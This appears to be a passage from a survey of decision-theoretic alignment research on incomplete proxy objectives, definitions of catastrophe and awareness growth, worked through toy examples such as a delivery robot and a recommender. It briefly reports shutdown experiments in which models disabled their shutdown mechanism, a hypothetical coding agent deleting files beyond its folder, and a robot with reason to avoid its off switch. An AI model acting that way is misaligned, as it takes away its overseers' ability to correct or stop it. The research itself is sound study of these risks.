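$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact for every utility level u. A compact set contains its own edge and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition therefore means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. It ignores the lower bounds on the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can become as harmful as one likes. That is, for any proxy of this kind, any missing attribute and any utility level u, utility ends up at u or below if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

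The condition usually holds when returns diminish, so that each further gain in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. It fails in another of Neth's examples, where the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y always uses the same resources as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility. The best state therefore has x at its minimum, and maximising the proxy leads there even though the proxy omits x.

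Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it is too weak to guarantee that utility falls at all. In the example with happiness and beauty, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 points of each, but lowers it by 1.75 for someone who starts with 3 points of each. The theorem implies a loss only if beauty can fall far enough, which may not be possible.

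The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all the states as before, and maximising happiness still leads to the wrong one, but the condition now fails. On the new scale, however, utility falls only from about 0.999 in the best state to about 0.986 in the final one. If those are the right utilities for comparing gambles, the mistake hardly matters.

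### Limiting side effects and revising the proxy

One remedy is to have the robot leave the missing attributes alone. Suppose the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values. Then, as long as they stay at those values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is safe but can give up most of the possible gain. In the recommender, the missing attributes, diversity and well-being, initially use 92 of the 100 units of resources. Revenue and quality, at 2 each, already make the best use of the other 8, so the system can't improve anything.

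An attribute that nobody has named is also hard to hold constant. Researchers on side effects have therefore tried to limit changes to the world in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI system for making the likely state of the world differ from what it would have been without the system. An evacuated building differs greatly from a busy one, so a large enough penalty would stop the delivery robot from using the fire alarm.

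But it would do so only if the robot's model included the evacuation. A penalty calculated from the three variables in its decision network would not change when people left the building. Limiting side effects therefore requires modelling much more of the world than the utility function covers. A penalty on every change also applies to welcome changes as well as harmful ones.

Another remedy is for a person to inspect the results at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. Inspections alone guarantee nothing, because the robot could do enormous damage to a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first one. The plan with the best worst case is therefore to switch the robot off immediately. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy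 requires.

The person can then choose proxy attributes by their sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the extra utility from spending a little more of the resources on it. At the recommender's starting point, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and quality belong in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, an efficient robot improves true utility as long as it stays close enough to the starting state. Their proof also requires that utility is concave and the constraint function convex, a version of diminishing returns.

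The inspections have to come early enough. Someone who checks when revenue and quality have reached 5 should stop the recommender there, at the true optimum. But if the system has already raised them to 6.8 by the first inspection, true utility is 17.48, slightly below its starting value. In the fire alarm case, any inspection would come too late, because the building would already be empty.

The two remedies work best together. In each round, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others constant. From the same starting point, the recommender first balances revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5. In the second round it does the same with quality and well-being, and reaches the optimum of 20.

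This requires the strongest assumptions, since the robot must be efficient and must also avoid affecting anything outside the proxy. The person has to know how sensitive each attribute is, including well-being, which was left out of the proxy because it is hard to measure. A rough comparison may be enough when the values are as far apart as 0.25 and 0.07, but the comparison becomes harder as the system gets closer to the optimum. The robot also mustn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy, which is the problem behind the off-switch game.

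### Proxies that pass almost every test

A designer might instead try to list every attribute, or test the utility function until it agrees with people almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues show that neither approach excludes every dangerous proxy. In their model, f gives the value of each state of the world to people and g gives its value to the agent. The agent starts from a probability distribution p over states. As its optimising power k increases, it moves probability towards the states that g rates most highly, which produces a new distribution, Ω_k(g, p). The proxy g is η-catastrophic if

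$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)]\le\eta$$

for every starting distribution and every way of optimising that fits this description. In words, the expected human value ends up at η or below as power grows without limit. If η is the lowest value that f can take, the proxy is simply catastrophic.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, one for each of two approaching trains.

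| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent values three of the four settings correctly, but its one mistake makes it rank the crash first. One way to model growing power is to multiply each setting's initial probability by e^{kg} and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If the four settings are equally likely at first, the expected human value starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.26 when k is 10 and 0.006 when k is 50. If the agent had valued the crash at 0.85 instead of 1, it would have sent both trains straight once it was powerful. That error is nearly as large, but it does no harm in the limit because the crash no longer ranks first.

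Cross and colleagues first consider a world with a finite number of states, where training guarantees only that the agent's values are wrong on at most a share β of them. If people value no state at a perfect 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{|X|}$$

where |X| is the number of states. The proof is short. If β is smaller than this, the agent can't be wrong about even one state, so g is the same as f. Otherwise, we can take the state that people value least and let the agent value it at 1, as in the railway example. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so the guarantee would have to allow fewer than one error in a million.

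The requirement is looser when people consider some states perfect. A catastrophe then requires the agent to undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue a terrible one, since otherwise it might settle on a perfect state. If people assign at least three different values, the threshold for β becomes the number of perfect states plus one, divided by |X|. For example, if 99 states in 1,000 are perfect, no proxy that is wrong on fewer than 10% of states is catastrophic.

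When states vary continuously, no such test is strict enough. Suppose researchers sample states from a smooth distribution and require the agent's values to be within α of people's, except with probability below β. However small α and β are, Cross and colleagues can build a catastrophic proxy that passes. They start with the human value function and add a narrow spike that gives the worst state a value of 1, with some smaller adjustments elsewhere. A random sample will almost never hit a narrow enough spike, but a powerful optimiser will find the spike. If there is only one worst state, testing it directly would exclude the completely catastrophic proxies. But the spike could then be placed on a neighbouring state that is almost as bad.

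Even a utility function that includes every attribute can still lead to catastrophe if it weighs them wrongly. In the last of their three cases, Cross and colleagues assume that the proxy rises with every attribute people care about. The agent then ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which raising any attribute means lowering another. They prove that if the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

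The worst state on the recommender's frontier has a total of 10, where everything goes to a single attribute. Less extreme weights can also lower true utility, even when the proxy covers all four attributes. If revenue gets ten times the weight of each of the others, true utility ends at about 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 from leaving out two attributes and weighting the other two correctly. If revenue gets only twice the weight of each of the others, true utility ends at 18.9. Including every attribute still gives some protection, since the agent can't end up with all four at 0.

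### How likely a catastrophic proxy is

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training will produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. To find the probability of catastrophe, we would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, because trained models seem to favour them too, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

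The railway example can show how much depends on that distribution. Suppose training gets one of the four settings wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent then causes a crash only if training gets the crash setting wrong and the new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%.

Now suppose there are twenty switches and a quarter of the settings lead to a crash. No setting is truly worth more than 0.9, and training gets only 1% of them wrong, again with random values. The error rate is much lower, but there are still about 10,500 errors, of which about 1,050 score above 0.9. The setting the agent scores highest is almost certain to be one of those. Its true value is on average no better than that of a random setting, so the probability of a crash is about 25%. Searching for the highest score tends to select errors, and a larger world contains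 more of them.

Real errors are unlikely to be scattered at random like this. A model that has learned that crashes are bad would probably be right about most kinds of crash, and then the risk would be much lower. But it might make the same mistake about a whole class of crashes, such as those on a type of track missing from its training data. The test in the finite case can't distinguish between these possibilities because it counts only the share of states that are wrong.

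Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance with a quantilizer. Inverse reward design could also help, but only with attributes on the agent's list of features.

### The difference between falling short and catastrophe

Much of the theory measures an agent against the best possible result, which here is 20. By that standard, the recommender loses 2.4 points at the start and 5.9 at the end, even though at the start it hasn't made anything worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a useful definition has to separate a missed improvement from real harm. They also object to Cross and colleagues' use of the worst possible result as the standard for catastrophe. Only a malicious agent would aim for that result, and the usual worry is that an agent will ruin things as a side effect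 of pursuing something else.

They use two other reference points. Baseline value, V^∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. More precisely, it is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

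$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

When η is 0, the agent only has to do no better than the baseline, and when η is 1, it has undone the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary state of the world.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 48 by 48 squares containing one especially good square and one especially bad one. People have already moved the world fairly close to the good square and will keep moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from the improvements people would make later. Orthogonal value is 0, because an arbitrary square is as likely to be near the bad square as near the good one. An agent that achieves 7 is harmful, but it removes only about a tenth of the value people would otherwise have had, while an agent that achieves 3.9 removes half.

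Their other example, the computer game Minecraft, is closer to the ordinary meaning of catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city, and an AI agent arrives to help. Choosing the contents of every block in the world at random would destroy the city. The worst possible world would be different, perhaps one with a city of giant spiders if the player is terrified of them. A random world would almost never contain such a city, so it is catastrophic without being the worst case.

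The expected values average over what Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty. A designer may know every relevant fact and still not know which program would express their preferences, because they haven't yet written it. Marklund and colleagues assume the designer could write it given enough time, but an owner with incomplete preferences might have no single function to write down.

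Averaging can hide a rare disaster. In the grid, a design that achieves 7.9 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other averages about 7.82. That is above the baseline, so the design counts as beneficial even though it sometimes loses all the value.

In small models, the result can depend heavily on which distribution counts as simplest. Suppose the recommender's baseline is its starting utility, 17.56, and the proxy lowers utility to 14.14. If the simplest distribution is uniform over feasible states, its expected utility is about 13.6, so the system has undone about 86% of the difference between the baseline and that value. If the simplest distribution instead puts all its probability on the state with every attribute at 0, the figure is only 19%. Marklund and colleagues accept that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language, but argue that this makes little difference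 in Minecraft, because no very short program in an ordinary language is likely to describe a desirable city. Their definition therefore seems better suited to complicated worlds than to a model with four numbers.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that catastrophe comes from competence. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people can run the grid as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. It has to be competent to do serious damage. Competence isn't always necessary, since setting the two railway switches at random would cause a crash one time in four.

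The paper's results apply to fixed objectives that score outcomes, not to training an agent to imitate people's actions. It argues that making such an objective safe for a very capable agent would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The alternative is to limit the agent's capabilities, and the paper claims that the right limit both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. The recommender does both if it stops when the proxy reaches 10. But to know that 10 is the right place to stop, a designer would already have to know a good deal about the attributes missing from the proxy.

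An early version of that paper defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. Marklund and colleagues now reject this definition because it assumes what such an agent would do. Using orthogonal value instead leaves open whether highly capable agents cause catastrophes.

### What real systems can show

Content recommendation is probably the best real example of an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell blame the gap between engagement metrics and what people value for some of the clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation online. But they show utility rising and then falling only in a model of a recommender, not on a real platform. Neth cites 2023 experiments in which Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when training AI systems against a simplified model of the true reward. These results support the prediction that heavily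 optimising a proxy can backfire, but they don't show that the losses are unlimited. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, most published examples of reward hacking are benign.

The theorems are about agents that maximise an explicit function. Language-model agents are not known to do this, and Neth notes that treating AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial. Developers train these agents with reward functions, but a trained model need not contain a copy of its reward function or try to maximise it.

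This makes it hard to interpret an agent that goes beyond what its user authorised. In the shutdown experiments mentioned earlier, a utility function that left out obedience could explain why models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. But an agent maximising a fixed function that gave no weight to the instruction to allow shutdown would behave the same way wherever the instruction appeared. Most of the models resisted more often when it was in the system prompt, so how they interpret instructions seems to matter too.

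Suppose a coding agent deletes files outside the folder it was told to work in. The agent's objective may leave out the user's other files, but the agent may also have misread the request or copied a habit from its training data. A developer could test this by varying how much the deletion helps with the task. If the agent is optimising an incomplete objective, it should delete more files when deletion helps more, whereas misreadings should be about equally common however much it helps. Adding an explicit rule about the other files would be less informative, because it could correct either a misreading or a gap in the objective.

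## Options and consequences that nobody listed in advance

The agent at the railway junction included the crash in its list of settings but gave it the wrong value. A delivery robot whose model has no outcome for falling onto somebody is unaware of that possibility, so it can't assign it a value or a probability.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore covers ordinary forgetfulness as well as the lack of a concept. In one of their examples, a conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, a cactus that had invaded Australia. She can release a moth or keep uprooting the plants by hand, and she doubts whether the moth will eat them. But it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead, or that a chemical might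 be safer than a moth. The real moth eradicated the cactus in the 1920s. Other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly, so the moth's success doesn't show that her list of options and consequences was long enough.

A decision can also be right despite an omission. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, climate change played no part in the decision, although it is now one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower to coal. Steele and Stefánsson add that people can't predict what they will become aware of but can learn which situations tend to surprise them. The simplest way to account for unlisted options and consequences relies on this knowledge.

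### A catch-all outcome

The designer can add an outcome that stands for everything not on the list. Suppose the short way has a 0.001 chance of an unlisted disaster with utility v, and the designer scales down its other probabilities to make room. The short way with pads is then worth 0.999 × 83 + 0.001v, while the long way without pads is still worth 79.2. The robot should change its route if v is below about −3,717. For a disaster with probability p, the break-even utility is

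$$v = 83-\frac{3.8}{p}$$

| Chance of an unlisted disaster on the short way | The long way is better if the disaster's utility is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −297 |
| 0.001 | −3,717 |
| 0.0001 | −37,917 |

Nobody has specified the utility of an unlisted consequence, and the owner can't supply it through a standard gamble, the usual method, because that requires a description of what the person might get. Records of past deliveries could show how often something unlisted happened, but they are a weaker guide to how bad the next surprise might be, since the worst ones are rare.

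If both routes have the same chance of the same disaster, the catch-all lowers both values equally and the short way still has the higher value, whatever v is. If the long way has half the short way's chance of disaster, v has to be below about −7,513 to change the route. So the designer needs some idea of which plan is more exposed to surprises, as well as how bad those surprises are.

Many philosophers think that catch-all propositions are defective and that Bayesians therefore can't explain how awareness grows. De Canson rejects this argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In her view, an agent whose awareness grows becomes better at telling possibilities apart, so orthodox Bayesian theory needs no amendment.

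This suggests a way to update the catch-all when the designer names part of it. Suppose the unlisted disasters have a total probability of 0.001 and an average utility of −5,000. The designer then realises that the robot could fall on somebody, and gives this a probability of 0.0004 and a utility of −10,000. If the original estimates were right, the remaining disasters have a probability of 0.0006 and an average utility of about −1,667. But the designer may instead conclude that the original total probability was too low, because the first disaster to come to mind was so bad.

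A catch-all doesn't help when an option is missing, because the robot can't carry out the instruction "do something that nobody has thought of". The designer could list "search for more options" as an action, but would then need to estimate how likely the search is to find something better.

### Keeping the old probabilities in proportion

When the designer made room for the disaster above, the probabilities of an accident and a safe trip on the short way fell from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1998 and 0.7992, so a safe trip remained four times as likely as an accident. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give axioms which imply that a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to their probabilities. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent rules out some possibilities and divides their probability among the rest in proportion.

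Karni and Vierø build the possible states from the agent's lists of acts and consequences. Each state specifies which consequence every act would have. If there are two routes, and each can end in a fall or a safe trip, there are 2² = 4 states. If the designer discovers a new consequence, falling onto somebody, there are 3² = 9 states. The probabilities of the four old states stay in the same ratios to one another, but some of their total probability shifts to the five new states.

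If the designer discovers the lift instead, there are 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits into two, one in which the lift would be safe and one in which it wouldn't. The ratios between the pairs' probabilities are the same as those between the old states' probabilities, and the pairs cover every case, so each pair has the same probability as the old state it came from.

Agents can also discover a link between an act and a consequence they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. In Karni and Vierø's framework, the state in which the act has that consequence was already on the list, with a probability of zero. After the discovery, the agent gives it a positive probability and scales down the others.

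Under the central axiom for new consequences, a discovery shouldn't change which of two acts the agent prefers if both acts have the same results in all the new states. This resembles the substitutability axiom behind expected utility, under which the parts two options share also don't affect the choice between them.

The rule doesn't determine how probable the new consequence is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply a prior either, and that in both cases the missing probabilities come from the agent's own preferences. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a designer who needs a probability for falling onto somebody still has to get it from another source.

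### When a discovery changes the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state the rule for any two incompatible basic propositions A and B that have positive probability before the discovery:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

P⁺ is the probability after you become aware of a new possibility. The rule applies only to basic propositions, because applying it to A and "not A" would forbid any change in the probability of A. Suppose you think tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and you have considered only thrillers and comedies. If you then realise that it could be a drama, you should still think German twice as likely as French.

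They accept that the rule is sound under its advocates' assumptions, but deny that it applies to every growth in awareness. Becoming aware of something new can also change how someone understands the old propositions, and then there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

An invented case with the delivery robot shows how this could matter. Suppose the robot was late on 20 out of 100 trips by the short way, and the designer estimated the accident rate by assuming that an accident caused every delay. The designer then realises that people on the stairs might have held the robot up, and judges that this explains half of the delays. Without any new data, the probability of an accident should fall from 0.2 to 0.1, while the probability of an uneventful trip stays at 0.8. Suppose also that being held up makes a safe trip 10 points worse.

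| Probabilities on the short way | Accident | Held up | Uneventful | Value with pads | Value without pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ratio kept | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Delays explained again | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 88.0 | 89.3 |

The robot should wear the pads if the old ratio holds, and leave them behind if it doesn't. A defender of the rule could say that the designer first became aware of a possibility and then reinterpreted old evidence, and that the rule covers only the first step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a related proposal in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He separates revising one's awareness from extending one's beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for the extension. Here, the designer would first have to decide whether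 "late" still means "had an accident".

Karni has since relaxed the original theory with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old states. This change doesn't cover the example above, where an accident has become less likely but is still possible.

### Utilities beyond the ends of the scale

A new outcome also needs a utility. Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes, so the old utilities carry over. Their axioms don't limit the utility of the new outcome, which may be higher than that of the best old outcome or lower than that of the worst.

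The robot's scale runs from 0 for an unpadded fall on the long way to 100 for a quick and safe delivery. To place something worse than 0, we can turn the standard gamble round. Suppose the owner is indifferent between the old worst world for certain and a gamble with a chance q of the disaster and a chance 1 − q of the best world. The disaster's utility v then satisfies

$$qv+100(1-q)=0$$

A utility of −3,717 corresponds to a q of about 2.6%. So a 0.001 chance of the disaster is enough to make the long way better if the owner would rather have a severely damaged robot than take a gamble with a 2.6% chance of the disaster and a 97.4% chance of a perfect delivery.

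We could rescale the utilities so that the disaster is 0 and the best world is still 100. All eight original worlds would then lie between about 97.4 and 100. This wouldn't change the best plan, but small errors would matter much more. An error of one point on the new scale would equal about 38 points on the old one, ten times the lead of the short way with pads over the long way without them.

If the scale can keep growing, expected utility may not exist. Suppose there is an endless list of possible disasters, each half as likely as the one before but four times as bad. Each disaster then lowers expected utility by twice as much as the previous one, so the total has no finite value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a general result of this kind. It considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every environment a computer program could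 produce, where a program can also calculate positive lower bounds on those probabilities. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. If a program can also find perceptions with arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The proof uses environments whose utilities grow in size faster than their probabilities shrink.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a utility function with upper and lower limits. This guarantees that the sum exists, but a designer still has to choose them. A 0.001 chance of disaster could change the robot's route if the lower limit were −10,000, but not if it were −1,000.

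### Keeping options open

Instead of putting a value on surprises, an agent can prefer plans that leave it able to respond to them. The economist David Kreps gave this idea a formal basis in 1979, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered someone who chooses a menu now and picks an option from it later. Suppose their ranking of menus is complete and transitive, a larger menu is never worse, and options that add nothing to a menu still add nothing when that menu grows. Kreps showed that the value of a menu M can then take the form

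$$V(M)=\sum_s \max_{d\in M}u_s(d)$$

Each s is a hidden state the person might be in when they pick. The person doesn't have to list these states, because the theorem derives them from how the person ranks menus.

Suppose the robot can first go to a lobby where both routes begin and choose a route there, but the detour subtracts 1 point. The detour is pointless in the original model, because the robot would choose the short way anyway. An owner who still wants the robot to go to the lobby might think there is a 5% chance that something will make the long way better by 20 points, or a 1% chance that something will make it better by 100. Both explanations fit Kreps's formula equally well, because each u_s already combines a probability with a utility. The designer doesn't need to separate the two for this choice, and asking whether keeping the choice open is worth a point may be easier than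 asking about a disaster that nobody can describe.

But flexibility helps only if the robot can recognise the surprise and evaluate it in time. If the robot can't detect people, waiting in the lobby won't help it find out whether anyone is on the stairs. The robot also can't choose an option that isn't on its list, so it still can't take the lift. It also matters whose options the robot tries to preserve. A robot that valued its own options would have a reason to avoid the off switch, because shutting down removes them all, while one that valued its owner's options would have a reason to keep the switch working.

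### Utilities for propositions

The robot's table assigns utilities to complete worlds, which is why every discovery seems to require a new table. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, assigns them to propositions such as "the robot falls on the short way while wearing pads". Nobody has to describe a complete world in which the proposition is true. If A and B are incompatible and at least one has a positive probability, their utilities must satisfy

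$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this approach in a 2020 post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He holds that an agent can have coherent preferences without a function that calculates the utility of each complete world. A standard example is an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. A program that reads an endless history step by step can never confirm that nobody will press the button, so it can't calculate the utility of a history in which nobody does. An agent that values propositions can still prefer "somebody presses the button" to "nobody ever does".

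With propositions, the designer can add detail when it matters. Suppose the designer realises that 1% of all falls would land on somebody, and gives those falls a utility of −3,000. The table gave a padded fall on the short way a utility of 35. If that figure was an average over all such falls, the ones that land on nobody must have a utility of about 65.7. If the other figures for falls were also averages, no plan changes in value.

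But the owner may have given the figure of 35 while picturing a fall that hurt nobody. The average is then 0.99 × 35 + 0.01 × (−3,000), or 4.65. If we correct the other three falls in the same way, the short way with pads is worth about 76.9 and the long way without pads is best at 78.9. Jeffrey's formula allows either reading, so somebody has to ask the owner what the original answer covered.

The theory is therefore better at accommodating new distinctions than at finding them. The freedom it allows in choosing a utility function also means that there may be no best policy when there is no last step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever earns nothing, so no policy is best. To guarantee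 that a best policy exists, they require utility functions to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. The preference about the button does not meet this condition.

### Revising a causal model after a surprise

An agent that can't anticipate a consequence may still be able to learn from it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent with beliefs about how its actions cause their effects. If any causal model it considers possible can explain what it sees, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. If none can, it switches to other beliefs that the theorist has specified for that situation.

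One of the paper's examples is a governor in colonial India who wants fewer cobras. He considers a bounty on dead cobras, believing that people will hunt the snakes until they disappear. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the actual utility is −5. The governor's model can't explain the increase in cobras, so he adopts one that includes breeding, and then withdraws the bounty.

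This is a reasonable account of how someone might recover from a mistake, but the governor learns only after the number of snakes has risen. His new model also comes from the theorists, who had already included breeding among their framework's variables and specified that he would turn to the correct model. A robot whose software has no variable for people would need a designer to add one.

An agent may also never be surprised. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, a tribe believes that the sun will rise only if they perform a ritual each morning. They never miss a day, so they never see evidence against the belief. Similarly, if a catch-all disaster made a delivery robot avoid the short way, the robot would never collect the evidence that might show the short way to be safe.

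Halpern and colleagues say that an agent is in a steady state when its best action produces no evidence that changes its beliefs. They prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if nothing in the environment is random and the correct model is among those it could come to believe. This is because there are finitely many models, and each change of belief rules out at least one.

When outcomes are random, the agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent considers only two models. In one model, the first action succeeds 75% of the time and the second 50%, and in the other model these rates are swapped. The agent keeps choosing the action it thinks is better, sees it succeed only half the time, and eventually concludes that the other model is right. It then switches actions and the same thing happens, so it alternates for ever.

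They also model an agent that expects to be surprised without knowing how. If V(a) is the ordinary value of action a and ξ(a) is the probability that it leads to a surprise, the agent values a at

$$\xi(a)\,v^*+\bigl(1-\xi(a)\bigr)V(a)$$

Here v* is the agent's best guess at the value of learning something that overturns its beliefs. For a single trip, the calculation is the same as for the catch-all, and a v* of −3,717 gives the same result. But v* can also be high, because what the agent learns may improve its later decisions. If v* is 90 and only the long way without pads has a chance of a surprise, say 40%, that plan is worth 83.5 and beats the short way with pads. So v* can make the robot either avoid surprises or seek them, and the designer can't determine from the formula which it should do.

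### Goals whose concepts disappear

An agent may replace its model of the world instead of just adding outcomes to it, and the new model may not contain the things its utility function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

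Such an agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of what it perceives, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal is a reward signal may try to manipulate the signal.

His alternative is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one. Let φ(s₀ | s₁) be the degree to which the new state s₁ corresponds to the old state s₀, with the degrees for each new state adding up to 1. The new utility function is

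$$U_1(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}\varphi(s_0\mid s_1)\,U_0(s_0)$$

A program searches for the translation φ and a similar one in the opposite direction. It tries to make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will perceive match when translated either way.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. Ten runs of the search found several different solutions. The best one matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct.

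The translation would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four positions from the left. The same φ gives a utility of about 0.5 to the third of the five new positions and 1 to the fourth. That is right if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "three along from the left". The models have the same structure in either case, so we can't tell from it which one the designer meant.

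Such a translation also can't produce a utility outside the old range, because each new utility is a weighted average of old ones. If a new model separates falling onto somebody from an ordinary fall, and φ matches both with the old "accident", both get the same utility, and a disaster worth −3,717 can't appear. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

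### Hypotheses that run out of predictions

Some theoretical agents start with an enormous list of hypotheses. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, mixes together all the environments that a broad class of programs can describe, giving more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs stop producing predictions after a while, and no algorithm can find and remove them all in advance. Even with so many hypotheses, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1.

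The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which here assigns the missing probability to whichever continuation has the lowest utility.

The interpretation of missing probability can change the best choice. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 2. Each time it chooses the second action, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Wyeth and Hutter give the values under the death interpretation, and similar sums give the values below for the other interpretations.

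| Treatment of the missing probability | Always take 1 | Always take 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and gets nothing more | 1 | 0.67 |
| The agent gets the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on | 1 | 1.33 |
| The agent ignores it and rescales the rest | 1 | 2 |

If the lowest possible reward is m, the middle treatment values "always take 2" at ⅔(1 + m), which is the same as death when m is 0. The agent prefers to take 2 when m is more than 0.5. So an agent that assumes the worst can assume only the worst outcome on its list, and its choice again depends on where the scale ends.

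Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They have a mathematical reason to be interested in the pessimistic version, since it can be easier to approximate by computation, but this isn't evidence that it would lead to better choices.

### Language models that write their own lists

A language model can suggest options and outcomes that a designer never entered in a table. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, DeLLMa, in which a language model identifies hidden factors in a decision, forecasts their probabilities and constructs a utility function, and the method then picks the best action. This automates much of what the robot's designer did by hand. But a good final choice wouldn't show that the list of factors was complete, because a decision can be right even when an important reason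 is missing, as with Iceland's hydropower plant.

PlanU is a method for planning when actions have uncertain results. It searches through possible sequences of actions and keeps a range of possible returns for each one, while similar methods keep only an average. It also gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a simple investment task, one stock always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing, so the first has the higher average return, 0.9 compared with 0.6.

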